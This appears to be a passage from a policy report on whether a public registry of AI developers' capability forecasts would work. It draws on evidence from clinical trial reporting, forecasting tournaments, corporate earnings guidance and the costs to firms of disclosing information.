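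Naming a sponsor seems to work better when a fine may follow. The FDA's list records a later response letter for six of the first eight public notices. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, says the notices have been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. But the FDA had selected these few sponsors and privately warned each one before issuing the public notice. Their responses don't show how much of the effect came from publicity and how much from the threat of a daily fine.

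UAEM also petitioned the FDA to publish its pre-notices, arguing that publicity might make enforcement more effective. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish them but refused to increase its use of fines.

In Europe, outside checking has helped prompt a regulator to act. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, examined 7,274 trials, ranked the sponsors and built a live tracker. Sponsors had met the reporting requirement for about half of the trials. The EU has since introduced a new law and a new register, but the same problem appeared. Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*, reports that in May his campaign site, TranspariMED, publicised an academic study which found that half of trials were breaking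 the new law. Twenty health groups wrote to the European Medicines Agency in June, and the agency announced several measures in July. By November it was publishing reporting rates every quarter, and national regulators could see which of their trials were overdue.

According to the agency's latest figures, fewer than 10% of trials that owe results are missing them. A sponsor that reports late has still broken the law, but its results are no longer missing, so this doesn't establish that violations fell from half to a tenth in six months. Regulators also don't appear to check whether the documents contain everything the law requires. Some earlier documents lacked basic outcome data.

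Europe rarely imposes fines either, according to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026). In France, sponsors posted results within three years for 69% of private-sector trials completed in 2021 but only 21% of public-sector ones. Drug companies probably do better because they need regulators' goodwill and can afford staff to handle the paperwork. If so, a public ranking affects them partly because regulators might read it.

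### How far the comparison with AI holds

The history of clinical trial registration is good evidence about whether people file entries, keep to them and report what happened. But trial investigators, unlike developers in a forecast registry, don't register the result they expect, so this history provides no evidence on whether public scoring would make forecasts more accurate or honest.

A developer whose forecast fails has to explain a public mistake as well as the result, while an investigator whose drug fails has only a disappointing result to explain. The developer may therefore be more tempted to switch benchmarks or delay. AI companies like to advertise high scores, so they will seldom hide those, even when the forecast was too low. They are most likely to withhold disappointing scores and evidence of dangerous abilities.

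Trial registries hold hundreds of thousands of trials, whereas an AI registry would cover only a few large training runs and so be much easier to police. If ten developers each trained two large models a year and registered ten forecasts for each model, there would be 200 forecasts to check. Goldacre and colleagues needed at most seven hours to check a trial. At seven hours per forecast, the work would take 1,400 hours, which one full-time employee could complete in a year if the developers had published their results.

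Leading AI developers also resemble the sponsors that report best, which are large organisations that run many trials. Like those sponsors, they have legal departments and expect to file again. Much of the failure to report in medicine comes from sponsors that run few trials and have no system for posting results, and an AI registry would have few such participants. Resources don't guarantee compliance, however, as US government bodies have a poor reporting record.

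Secrecy is a more serious problem for AI than for clinical trials. Investigators can hardly run a trial without hospitals, patients and an ethics committee knowing about it, whereas a developer can train a model in its own data centre and keep it for internal use. If the developer doesn't register the run, outsiders may never know that an entry is missing. The Oxford tracker can list overdue results only because sponsors have registered the trials, and a tracker for AI would need a similarly complete list of training runs. Belfield proposes that companies disclose when training will begin and how much compute it will use, which would help to create such a list.

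The largest difference is that an AI company doesn't need a journal to reach the public. It can announce a model on its own website, with whichever test results it chooses. In most places it can also sell the model without regulatory approval, which a drug company needs.

Other organisations could take on part of the journals' role. Public leaderboard operators could list only models with a registry entry, and governments and large businesses could ask for an entry before buying. Leaderboard operators would have less influence than the journals did in 2005, since developers can publish their scores elsewhere. Large customers would have more influence if several acted together. An outside evaluator such as METR could refuse to test unregistered models, but the public would then lose safety information about the developers that already disclose least. Any of these organisations might also repeat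 the journals' mistake of checking that an entry exists but not whether the developer kept to it.

### Whether reputation can work without penalties

DeVito and colleagues believe that reporting will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines and other sanctions, and that public audit is useful while enforcement is lacking. Their figures support a strong objection to a purely voluntary AI registry. Many trial sponsors fail to report even though they have a legal duty to do so and an ethical duty to the patients who volunteered. An AI company would have neither duty, only a promise to publish something that might embarrass it.

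Defenders of registration can reply that it has made the failures visible. Anyone can find out which sponsors owe results for which trials and how overdue those results are. Doctors can treat a study with a switched outcome more sceptically even if the journal refuses to correct it, and campaigners can take a list of missing results to a regulator, as they did in Europe.

Visibility helped, but action in the United States was slow. The FDA issued its first notice 21 years after ClinicalTrials.gov opened, and sent its mass reminders five years after that. Leading AI developers replace their models within months. If public pressure from a registry took even three years to make a developer report its results, few people would still be using the models concerned.

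The two sides disagree mainly about who will act on what registration reveals, and less about its value. In clinical trials, reputation mattered most when it affected something the sponsor needed, such as publication in a journal. If reputation had no such effect for AI developers, a registry would probably attract entries from those that expected to look good, and the first embarrassing results would appear late or not at all.

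A modest penalty for missing results would address this without punishing developers for honest mistakes in their forecasts. It would have to be larger than the penalty for trials, which is $10,000 a day. That comes to only $3.65 million a year, which would hardly affect a leading AI company. The penalty should also apply automatically after a fixed deadline. The FDA can choose whether to fine sponsors, and in the almost ten years since the rule took effect, they have learned that it doesn't.

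## What happens when other forecasters are scored

Clinical trial registries record plans rather than predictions, so evidence on how scoring affects predictions has to come from other fields. Volunteers in a forecasting tournament were more accurate when organisers judged them on their results rather than their methods. Investors trust companies more when their profit forecasts have been reliable, but managers sometimes adjust their accounts to match a forecast, or stop forecasting after missing one. Official economic forecasters publish careful studies of their own errors, but it is hard to show that these studies have made later forecasts more accurate.

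### Forecasting tournaments

Tetlock and Mellers (2011) argued in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that politicians blame US intelligence agencies both for missing threats and for raising false alarms, often over events that nobody could have predicted. Without an agreed measure of accuracy, nobody can tell whether the agencies forecast badly or were unlucky. AI developers may come to share this problem. In 2011 IARPA, a US government body that funds intelligence research, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities of world events.

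*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments that the winning group ran during the tournament's first two years. About 1,600 volunteers took part in the first year and 940 in the second, not counting those who traded in prediction markets. There were 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, and gave some of them 45 minutes of training in checking how often similar events had happened before, averaging several estimates and guarding against overconfidence. In the second year, they also put the 60 best forecasters from the first year into elite teams of 12.

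The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for forecasts that people made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open. The tournament added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice what the formula used for Larch would give. Someone who always answered 50% on yes-or-no questions would score 0.5.

| Group | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
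| Alone, no training | 0.39 |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 |
| Team, no training | 0.32 |
| Team, trained | 0.28 |
| Elite team | 0.19 |

Working in a team helped more than training did. The elite teams did best, partly because the researchers had picked the best people for them. Their success also suggests that a track record can predict later accuracy. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the first year's leaders, called superforecasters, stayed accurate two years in a row, across hundreds of questions. If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have fallen back towards the average. Their skill may not extend to every subject, since superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study badly underestimated AI.

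These experiments can't show whether publishing scores improves accuracy, because every forecaster saw their own score and a leader board of the top 10% in their group. Anyone who answered enough questions received $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy, so the only rewards for being right were a better score and a place on the leader board. Some people worked very hard for these rewards. Members of the elite teams averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in the ordinary teams.

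### Judging results or judging methods

A registry could judge developers on how accurate their forecasts were or on how carefully they made them. The same research group compared the two approaches in the tournament's fourth year, from August 2014 to June 2015, with 1,850 people and 137 questions. The researchers told some forecasters that only accuracy would count. They judged others only on their methods, using measures such as how often people updated their forecasts and how useful other forecasters found their written reasoning. For the rest, accuracy and methods counted equally.

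The researchers then averaged the forecasts within each group. The average scored 0.28 for people judged on accuracy, 0.33 for those judged on methods, and 0.30 for those judged on both. The gap between accuracy and methods grew over the ten months. For individual forecasters, the gap was much smaller, at about 0.02.

Another set of forecasters received no feedback, and their averaged forecasts scored 0.41. The large difference between this score and 0.28 is the closest the tournament came to measuring the effect of scoring. But the researchers had recruited these forecasters separately and warned that the two groups were not well matched. The forecasters without feedback also had no training, although training made almost no difference in a related comparison of averaged forecasts.

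People judged on their methods wrote more persuasive explanations than people judged on accuracy. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the first group and 8.2% of those from the second. When readers changed their forecasts, both kinds of explanation improved them by about the same amount. These results support scoring a registry's forecasts on accuracy and asking developers to publish their reasoning beside them. They give weaker support to Chan's suggestion that a judge could grade the reasoning, because the group that wrote more persuasive explanations made slightly worse forecasts.

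Other experiments show that the result depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made better judgements when they had to answer for their methods on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a doctoral dissertation that Tetlock supervised, reports that holding people accountable generally did not improve their judgements on tasks that were politically charged or involved a lot of chance, and sometimes made those judgements worse.

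The tournament was unusually well suited to learning because its forecasters received a new accuracy score about three times a month, so they could find out what worked and adjust. A developer that trains two large models a year would get its scores in two batches, and its training methods might change between them. Unlike a company forecasting its own results, the volunteers also had no influence over the events they predicted and nothing to gain from one answer over another.

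### Profit forecasts and share prices

Many publicly traded companies publish forecasts of their own profits, known as earnings guidance. Like registry entries, these forecasts are dated and usually numerical, and the company reports the actual figure within months. Most are also voluntary and unaudited. They rarely include probabilities, but there are thousands of them, and investors who believe a bad one can lose money.

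Investors take past accuracy into account. *Management Forecast Credibility and Underreaction to News* (Ng, Tuna and Verdi, 2013) studied profit forecasts by American companies from 1996 to 2008. Share prices responded more strongly in the three days around a new forecast if the company's earlier forecasts had been accurate. The paper gives an example in which investors expect profits of 5 cents a share and the company forecasts 10 cents, which turns out to be right. If investors trust the company, they raise their estimate to 10 cents at once. If they don't, they might raise it to 7 cents at first, and to 10 only when the company reports its profits.

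Investors were too sceptical on average. In the three months after a forecast, shares in the companies whose forecasts contained the best news beat those with the worst by 4.6 percentage points, after adjustment for the general market, as prices caught up with that news. The gap was about 3 points smaller for companies with accurate records. Individual managers also benefit from accuracy. *Capital Market Consequences of Managers' Voluntary Disclosure Styles* finds that share prices respond more strongly to managers who have forecast accurately in the past.

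Investors may care even more about whether errors are predictable. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014), in *Management Forecast Consistency*, compare two imaginary managers. Manager A's forecasts are always 3 cents below the actual profit, while Manager B's are 1 cent too low half the time and 1 cent too high the other half. B is more accurate, but investors can get the exact profit by adding 3 cents to A's forecasts, and they have no way to correct B's. In 6,813 quarterly forecasts from 2002 to 2010, consistent errors increased a manager's influence on share prices and analysts' forecasts two to five times as much as accuracy did. Williams had found in 1996 that accurate managers had more influence, but this effect mostly disappeared once Hilary and colleagues controlled for consistency. Less experienced analysts and private investors still responded more to accuracy.

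Most managers who give quarterly guidance forecast too low, and sophisticated investors tolerate it. A developer whose benchmark forecasts were always 8 points too low could likewise have a good reputation among specialists, who would add 8. But officials or hospital managers who took the forecasts at face value would prepare too late. Even specialists couldn't correct a forecast of a rare dangerous ability this way, because they would need many outcomes to learn the size of the bias. Hilary and colleagues included only managers with at least six forecasts in the previous two years.

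Concern for reputation doesn't stop all companies from biasing their forecasts. When investors find it hard to detect bias, financially distressed companies tend to forecast too high and companies in concentrated industries tend to forecast too low. Phillip Stocken, who studies company forecasts, advises investors to examine managers' motives for pessimistic forecasts as closely as for optimistic ones, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school magazine. This advice seems to apply to AI developers too, because only a few companies train the most capable models.

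### Changing the result to fit the forecast

Reported profits depend partly on estimates, such as how much of the money customers owe will be paid. Managers have some freedom in setting accruals, the accounting entries for income and costs that have not yet become cash payments. *Short-term earnings guidance and accrual-based earnings management* (Call, Chen and colleagues, 2013) cites a 1999 study by Kasznik, which found that companies whose profits fell short of their own annual forecasts had made accounting choices that raised the reported figure.

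Forecasts by outsiders can have the same effect. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore, 2023) studied mergers between brokerage firms, which change the set of analysts who follow a company for reasons unrelated to its business. When the mergers moved the analysts' forecasts, the company's reported profits moved by the same amount, mainly through accruals. Some managers would change business decisions as well as accounting. In a survey of executives, *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, 55% said they would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing analysts' forecasts for that quarter.

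Call and colleagues' results for quarterly guidance are more reassuring. Companies that gave guidance showed fewer signs of manipulated accounts than similar companies that didn't, and those that gave it regularly showed the fewest. One explanation is that guidance brings analysts' expectations close to the manager's own, which leaves less of a gap to hide. The study covers only voluntary guidance, so it doesn't show what compulsory forecasts would do, and accounting scholars disagree about how well manipulation can be measured from published accounts. Still, together with the habit of forecasting low, the results suggest that managers are under the most pressure when someone else sets the target or when they have set themselves a hard one.

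An AI developer testing its own model would have more freedom than a finance director to make results match a forecast. No accounting standard specifies how many hours of elicitation a test needs, and no auditor signs off on the score. If missing a forecast had serious consequences, a developer could also do the equivalent of giving up a valuable project. For example, it might leave out safety training that would lower a benchmark score below its registered range. A registry therefore has a greater need for outsiders to run the tests when its audience cares more about accuracy.

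### Stopping after a miss

Companies can also protect their reputation by stopping guidance. Feng and Koch (2010), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy*, found that managers were less likely to give quarterly guidance after their earlier forecasts were too optimistic. Houston, Lev and Tucker, in *To Guide or Not to Guide?*, concluded that companies stop mainly because of poor performance, including missing analysts' forecasts.

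Investors treat a company's decision to stop issuing forecasts as bad news. Chen, Matsumoto and Rajgopal examined 96 companies that publicly stopped giving quarterly guidance between October 2000 and January 2006. The companies' shares fell by an average of 4.8% in the three days around the announcement, and larger falls tended to precede poor results.

In early 2020, during the pandemic, so many companies withdrew their guidance that investors did not penalize any one of them for it. Call, Melessa and Volant (2024), in *Do Firms Get “Stuck” Issuing Quarterly Earnings Guidance?*, followed 180 companies that had given guidance regularly and suspended it that spring. By the end of 2021, 110 had resumed and 70 had not, more than three times the usual rate of stopping. Before the pandemic, the 70 had missed analysts' expectations more often, and their shares had traded more heavily around profit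 announcements. But they had been no worse at meeting their own guidance, and their shares did well over the following year. Many of them seem to have wanted to stop for some time and to have continued only because stopping looked bad.

A registry could benefit from the same pressure. Once a developer had filed forecasts for several models, people would ask why it had filed none for the next. The pressure is much weaker at the start. OpenAI had published only one set of forecasts, for GPT-4, when it said it planned to register more, so outsiders couldn't point to an established practice. Companies may also be reluctant to start because they fear they couldn't stop. Executives in the survey said they tried to avoid setting disclosure precedents that would be hard to maintain. If all the leading developers withdrew from a registry in the same month, citing security, readers could infer as little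 about each developer as investors could about individual companies in 2020.

### Official economic forecasters

Official forecasters can't stop after a bad year, because forecasting is part of their job. The Office for Budget Responsibility has produced the UK government's economic and budget forecasts since 2010, and the law requires it to assess its past accuracy at least once a year. Its evaluation reports compare each forecast with what happened and break down the errors in its government borrowing forecasts by cause. Ministers may have changed taxes or spending after the forecast, the economy may have grown faster or slower than expected, or the office's models of tax and spending may have been wrong. A registry could break down a developer's errors in a similar way, using the assumptions stated in each entry.

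Forecasters can keep making an error for years after it has been published. After the financial crisis, the office repeatedly forecast a recovery in productivity growth that didn't come. The evaluations recorded the misses, but the office waited until November 2017 to cut its forecast sharply. This was defensible because nobody knew how long the slump would last, and a recovery in any given year was plausible. AI developers could make the same mistake if they kept expecting an unusually fast period of progress to end.

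The US Congressional Budget Office compares its economic forecasts with those of the president's administration and with an average of private forecasts. It reports the typical size of its errors and whether they lean in one direction. Its forecasts have generally been about as accurate as the other two, and it attributes many of the largest errors to events such as recessions, which most forecasters miss. The comparison serves to reassure rival politicians that nobody has bent the estimates to suit one side, a purpose Tetlock and Mellers also had in mind for intelligence agencies.

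The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to review its forecasting after inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, far above what the Bank had expected a year earlier. In his review, published in April 2024, Bernanke found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate but that other central banks had made comparable errors. He criticised the Bank's out-of-date software and recommended that staff study forecast errors more systematically. He also advised the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show the probabilities of a range of outcomes, and publish alternative scenarios. Scenarios may explain the Bank's thinking better, but nobody can score them if they don't include probabilities.

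It is hard to tell whether any of these evaluations improved accuracy, because one recession or jump in energy prices can affect forecast errors more than years of better modelling. Their effect on public trust is just as unclear, since people probably judge a central bank more by the prices they pay than by its reports on its own errors. The evaluations have mainly produced good explanations of forecast errors. An inaccurate official forecaster may face criticism, but it doesn't lose sales or share value, and the government still needs its next forecast.

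### Who would reward an accurate AI developer

Customers have the least reason to care whether a developer predicted its model's score, because they buy the finished model and can try it themselves. The exceptions are customers who have to plan ahead, such as a bank deciding how soon to replace software that a future model might break into. These customers would want to know whose warnings to believe, but they may be no larger or more numerous than the developer's other customers, and they could act on a company's warning without buying anything from it.

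Investors care about capability because it affects future sales. They would reward accuracy mainly by believing the developer's next forecast, as they do with profit forecasts. Being believed would help a developer that expected an impressive model but do little for one that expected a disappointing model. Investors also might not mind if a developer understated a danger that could bring tighter regulation. A private company's largest investors may be able to ask for its internal forecasts, in which case they would not need a public registry. Developers that sell shares to the public would also have to consider securities law on forward-looking statements.

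Staff may be a promising audience for the scores. The tournament volunteers worked hard for a fixed payment and a place on a leaderboard, and researchers who forecast training runs may value a reputation for accuracy among their peers. The share-price evidence suggests that track records can belong to people as well as companies, so a registry could name the team behind each entry if the team's members agreed. Employees can also see whether a public forecast matches the one their company uses to plan its work, which makes an insincere forecast riskier to publish.

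Insurers would have money at stake in the accuracy of developers' forecasts. Suppose an insurer agrees to cover a developer for $1 billion of damage from cyberattacks that use its next model. The insurer puts the chance of such a loss at 2% if the model reaches the danger level and 0.1% if it doesn't. If the developer forecasts a 10% chance of reaching the level, the insurer's expected loss is 0.1 × $20 million + 0.9 × $1 million, or $2.9 million. If the true chance is 30%, the expected loss is $6.7 million. An insurer that believed the forecast would undercharge by $3.8 million, so it would have good reason to check the developer's record and charge more if past forecasts had been too low. But insurers will do this only if developers buy such insurance, and developers will buy less of it if courts seldom hold them liable for what other people do with their models.

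Regulators could start sooner, because the EU code already lets developers consider their past accuracy when they set safety margins, and the AI Office could ask them to use scored forecasts for this. Developers might then exaggerate their forecasts to be safe, but the code places extra duties on those that foresee an unacceptable risk, which would discourage them from exaggerating.

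## What firms would lose by disclosing, and how the loss could be limited

A developer would have to weigh any reward for accurate forecasts, whether from insurers, staff or regulators, against what its rivals could learn from them. Rivals would learn the most from computing power and a model's expected loss, especially together, because these figures show how efficiently a company trains its models. They would learn much less from the chance that a model will reach a published danger level, which is the figure people outside the industry need most. A registry could publish that figure immediately and keep the more sensitive ones sealed until the results are in.

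### What a rival could work out

Belfield expects companies to call five of the eight items on his list commercially sensitive. Training dates suggest when a model will come out, and rivals might change their plans to compete with it. Computing power is a large part of the cost of training, so disclosing it would indicate how much a company spends. A description of the data could alert competitors to sources they didn't know about, and might help copyright owners sue. The expected capability and the size of the computing cluster give further clues about performance and costs.

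These items reveal much more in combination. Suppose a rival knows from its own experiments that its loss follows the curve L = C^−0.1 + 0.6, with C in units of 10^20 operations. Another developer registers an expected loss of 0.85, measured on the same text, for a run of 10^25 operations. The rival's methods would reach only 0.916 with that much computing power. To reach 0.85, the rival would need C^−0.1 to equal 0.25, so C would have to be 4^10, or about a million, which is about 10^26 operations. The rival now knows that someone has found a way to get the same result with a tenth of the computing power, and that it is worth looking for. The rival could not have learned this from the loss alone, because the developer might simply have been planning a bigger run.

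If a developer discloses the computing power and dates of a training run, rivals can estimate its spending and equipment. Larch, the invented developer, planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. If each of its processors does 10^15 useful operations a second, the run will take about 56 million processor-hours. At $3 per processor-hour, that costs about $167 million. If Larch also says that training will last 100 days, a rival can calculate that Larch will use about 23,000 processors.

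The choice of benchmark can reveal a company's product plans. A developer that registers a forecast for legal drafting or robot control shows competitors which customers it is pursuing. A strong forecast may also persuade the developer's customers to wait for the next model. Osborne Computer, an early maker of portable computers, announced its next machines in 1983 while it was still selling its current one. Orders fell and the company went bankrupt that year, though historians dispute how much the announcement contributed. Most AI customers pay by the month or by use, so they have less reason to wait, but a business choosing a supplier for several years might delay its decision.

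Outsiders can learn a lot from a few numbers. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on November 22, 2026, and within two days Cotra and Denain had dated the change in its trend to February. A competitor with similar models could probably have gone further, for instance by checking which researchers OpenAI had hired in the months before the change.

### Why some companies would stay silent

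Economists use the term "proprietary cost" for the harm a company suffers when disclosure helps its rivals. *Discretionary Disclosure*, a 1983 paper by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia, is the standard account. It shows that a proprietary cost is enough to keep some companies silent. If disclosure had no costs and investors could trust it, even companies with mediocre news should disclose, because investors would assume that a silent company had something worse to hide.

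Suppose that a company's next model is worth between $0 and $100 billion, with every value equally likely, and only the managers know which. Disclosing the value would help rivals and cost the company $10 billion. Investors value a silent company at the average of all the companies that would choose silence. If t is the value at which managers are indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, then:

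t − 10 = t/2

This gives t = 20. Companies whose models are worth more than $20 billion disclose, and investors value each of the others at $10 billion. If the cost of disclosure rises to $30 billion, t rises to 60. Most companies then don't disclose, and investors value each of them at $30 billion.

A voluntary registry would attract developers with good news. The higher the cost of disclosure, the less pressure the registry would put on the others, because silence would be weaker evidence of bad news. Companies have a reason to exaggerate this cost, because outsiders can rarely check it and it gives a company with a disappointing model an excuse for silence. Verrecchia's model treats the cost as fixed, but in practice it varies between companies. The developer with the best training methods has the most to lose by giving rivals a hint of them, so it might stay silent despite having excellent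 news.

### Investors' lawsuits and competition law

Forecasts can move share prices, and investors who lose money on a wrong one may sue. Since 1995, US law has protected companies from many of these suits if they label a statement as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. But the protection covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering.

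US rules restrict what a company can say in public during its first public share sale. The exemption open to newcomers covers factual information that they release regularly, but not forecasts. Anthropic filed for such a sale on October 26, and the registration had not yet taken effect on November 17, the date of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). 机器之心 reports that Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. A registry that already existed might therefore have asked Anthropic for a forecast during the sale, and the company's lawyers would probably have told it not to file one.

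The problem would mostly disappear once the sale was over and Anthropic was filing regular reports. Listed companies such as Google and Meta can already use the protection. Even without it, a forecast that turns out wrong is not necessarily a false statement. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a company's registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, although it can mislead investors by leaving out facts about its basis. A developer that gave its forecast range an 80% chance has also told investors there is a 20% chance of a result outside it. It would be in more trouble if internal documents showed that its staff had put the chance at 40%, so it has a legal reason to register the number it believes. But defending a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins.

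Competition law is a smaller obstacle. Belfield notes that competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive, but argues that companies can safely share them with the public or a government. The risk is greater when a few companies exchange such information privately. He suggests they limit these exchanges to what is necessary, or go through a third party.

Public statements can also attract the attention of competition regulators. The European Commission investigated container shipping lines that had publicly announced planned price rises, suspecting that they were signalling to one another. In 2016, fourteen lines promised to change the practice. Capability forecasts differ from prices and are useful to people other than competitors, but planned computing power and release dates are closer to the kind of information that worries regulators, particularly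 when the heads of AI companies are calling for the industry to slow down together. A government or an independent body would therefore run the registry more safely than the companies themselves.

### Racing and embarrassment

Publishing forecasts could also make competition more dangerous. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by taking fewer precautions. In the model, the risk of disaster increased as teams learned more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety might put it ahead. If it knew nothing about its rivals, it would have less reason to think that any particular cut was worth the danger.

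The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything. Ignorance can also drive a race. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than it did, and this belief helped justify a large American build-up. AI companies already test each other's models as soon as they come out. Kaplan, for example, included OpenAI's released models in his comparison of capability scores. A forecast would give rivals several months' more notice of a model's capabilities. That might be enough for them to change a training schedule, but it would seldom reveal a competitor they had not known about.

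Competitors can also cite a developer's missed forecasts against it, while companies outside the registry have no record of misses. Each developer therefore has a reason to let others join first. A rule that covered every large developer at once would remove the disadvantage of joining early, although the leading developer would still reveal more useful information than one trying to catch up.

### What companies keep secret

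Companies have become more secretive about how they train their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs said in 2024 that it used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, but it gave no figure in 2025.

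The average fell partly because the index had new questions and new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. But these changes don't explain why a company would withdraw a type of figure it had already published. The five largest US developers in the index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. Asking companies for information may help. When the index first invited them to submit their own reports, in 2024, they made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions each.

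OpenAI withheld technical details of GPT-4 but said it planned to share more of them with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. When Google agreed to sign the EU code in July 2025, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. That December, xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to give up trade secrets.

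METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic provides the most direct evidence of what a company considers sensitive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and some of the removals were hard even to describe without revealing what they concealed. The subject of the assessment explains some of this caution. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share-sale documents to mean that its core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

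### What companies publish by choice

Yet the same companies sometimes publish figures that rivals would like to have. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss data, although he acknowledged that AI companies rarely share such data. His charts included three unreleased Anthropic models, whose losses 机器之心 gives as 0.238 in August 2026, 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. Anthropic's strongest released model, Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237. A competitor could infer that Anthropic had almost matched Fable 5.2 internally by August and gone well past it by November, at least in pretraining.

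Anthropic has volunteered other information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power between uses. Amodei's announcement in November revealed to competitors roughly when the next large run would begin. The share-sale documents, which the law requires, disclosed commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to Mowshowitz.

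A claim of commercial sensitivity can also be short-lived. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who said he had no inside information but strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's assessment contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic withheld the figures in early November and published them in early December, after OpenAI had released its own and commentators had thanked OpenAI for it.

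These disclosures don't prove that registering forecasts would do firms little harm, because they mostly describe work the companies had already done. Both companies' loss curves also showed unusually fast recent progress, which is the kind of news that Verrecchia's model predicts companies will share. A company whose loss curve had been nearly flat for a year might not have disclosed it. Still, the two disclosures make it hard to argue that any loss figure must stay secret indefinitely.

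### How drug companies' request for a delay turned out

Drug companies made a similar argument about trial registries. In 2005 the World Health Organization was settling on twenty facts that every registry should record about a trial. The industry considered five of them commercially sensitive: the scientific title, the treatment, the planned number of participants, the main outcome and the key secondary outcomes. It wanted the option to register these facts but delay their publication. Critics replied that doctors, patients and other researchers could make little use of an entry that lacked them.

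In May 2006 the organization decided that investigators should disclose all twenty facts when they register a trial. It put the interests of patients and the public above the companies' competitive concerns. Drug companies continued to register trials, but their continued registration doesn't show how much rivals learned.

Under US law, ClinicalTrials.gov normally keeps a medical device trial's entry hidden until the FDA has approved or cleared the device for some use. If the device never reaches the market, the entry can stay hidden permanently, so the public may never learn of trials that went badly. An AI registry would have the same gap if it kept forecasts sealed until the developer released its model, so it should unseal them on a set calendar date instead.

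In one respect, AI developers have a better case for secrecy than drug companies had. A patent usually protects a new drug even when competitors know about the trial, whereas developers protect many of their training methods only by keeping them secret. However, a registry doesn't need to include those methods. Readers need to know a trial's treatment and main outcome to understand it, but they can score a forecast of a benchmark result without knowing how the developer trained the model.

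### Ways to reveal less

The simplest way to limit the loss is to publish broad ranges. Sam McCandlish, for example, said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations. 机器之心 points out that California and New York use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their rules on frontier models, and that Anthropic has since June called for a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish therefore gave lawmakers good reason to think their threshold could miss leading models, without telling competitors the size of any run.

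A range would also have protected the developer that expected a loss of 0.85. If it had said only that it would use between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, the rival could have concluded only that the developer's methods were between one and ten times as efficient as its own. But other people outside the company would also learn less. An official could not tell whether a surprisingly good model came from a larger run or better methods, and a company could change its plans considerably while staying within a wide range.

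A developer could hide its starting point by forecasting only that its next model's loss will be, say, 0.03 lower than its previous model's, and disclosing the previous loss only to the judge. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that the change from one model to the next within a family matters most at first, even if nobody can compare companies. The public could still see whether the forecast was right, but it would not know how capable the model was and would have to trust the judge about both losses.

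A developer could also file its forecast with a regulator. The AI Office already receives companies' unredacted safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and the state exempts these summaries from its public records law. Belfield suggests dividing some information between the public and the government. For example, a company could tell the public that its security was adequate and tell its government exactly which measures it had taken.

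Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what the public can miss when a company writes two versions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put the speed-up just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that it was plausible the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

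The difference mattered because a doubling of the pace of progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement because METR had seen the private version and was free to publish its conclusion. A company that files its forecasts confidentially should give its reviewer the same freedom. Otherwise the regulator may know that the company forecasts badly while everyone else still trusts it. An anonymous industry average, like the one discussed in the EU, would not correct this.

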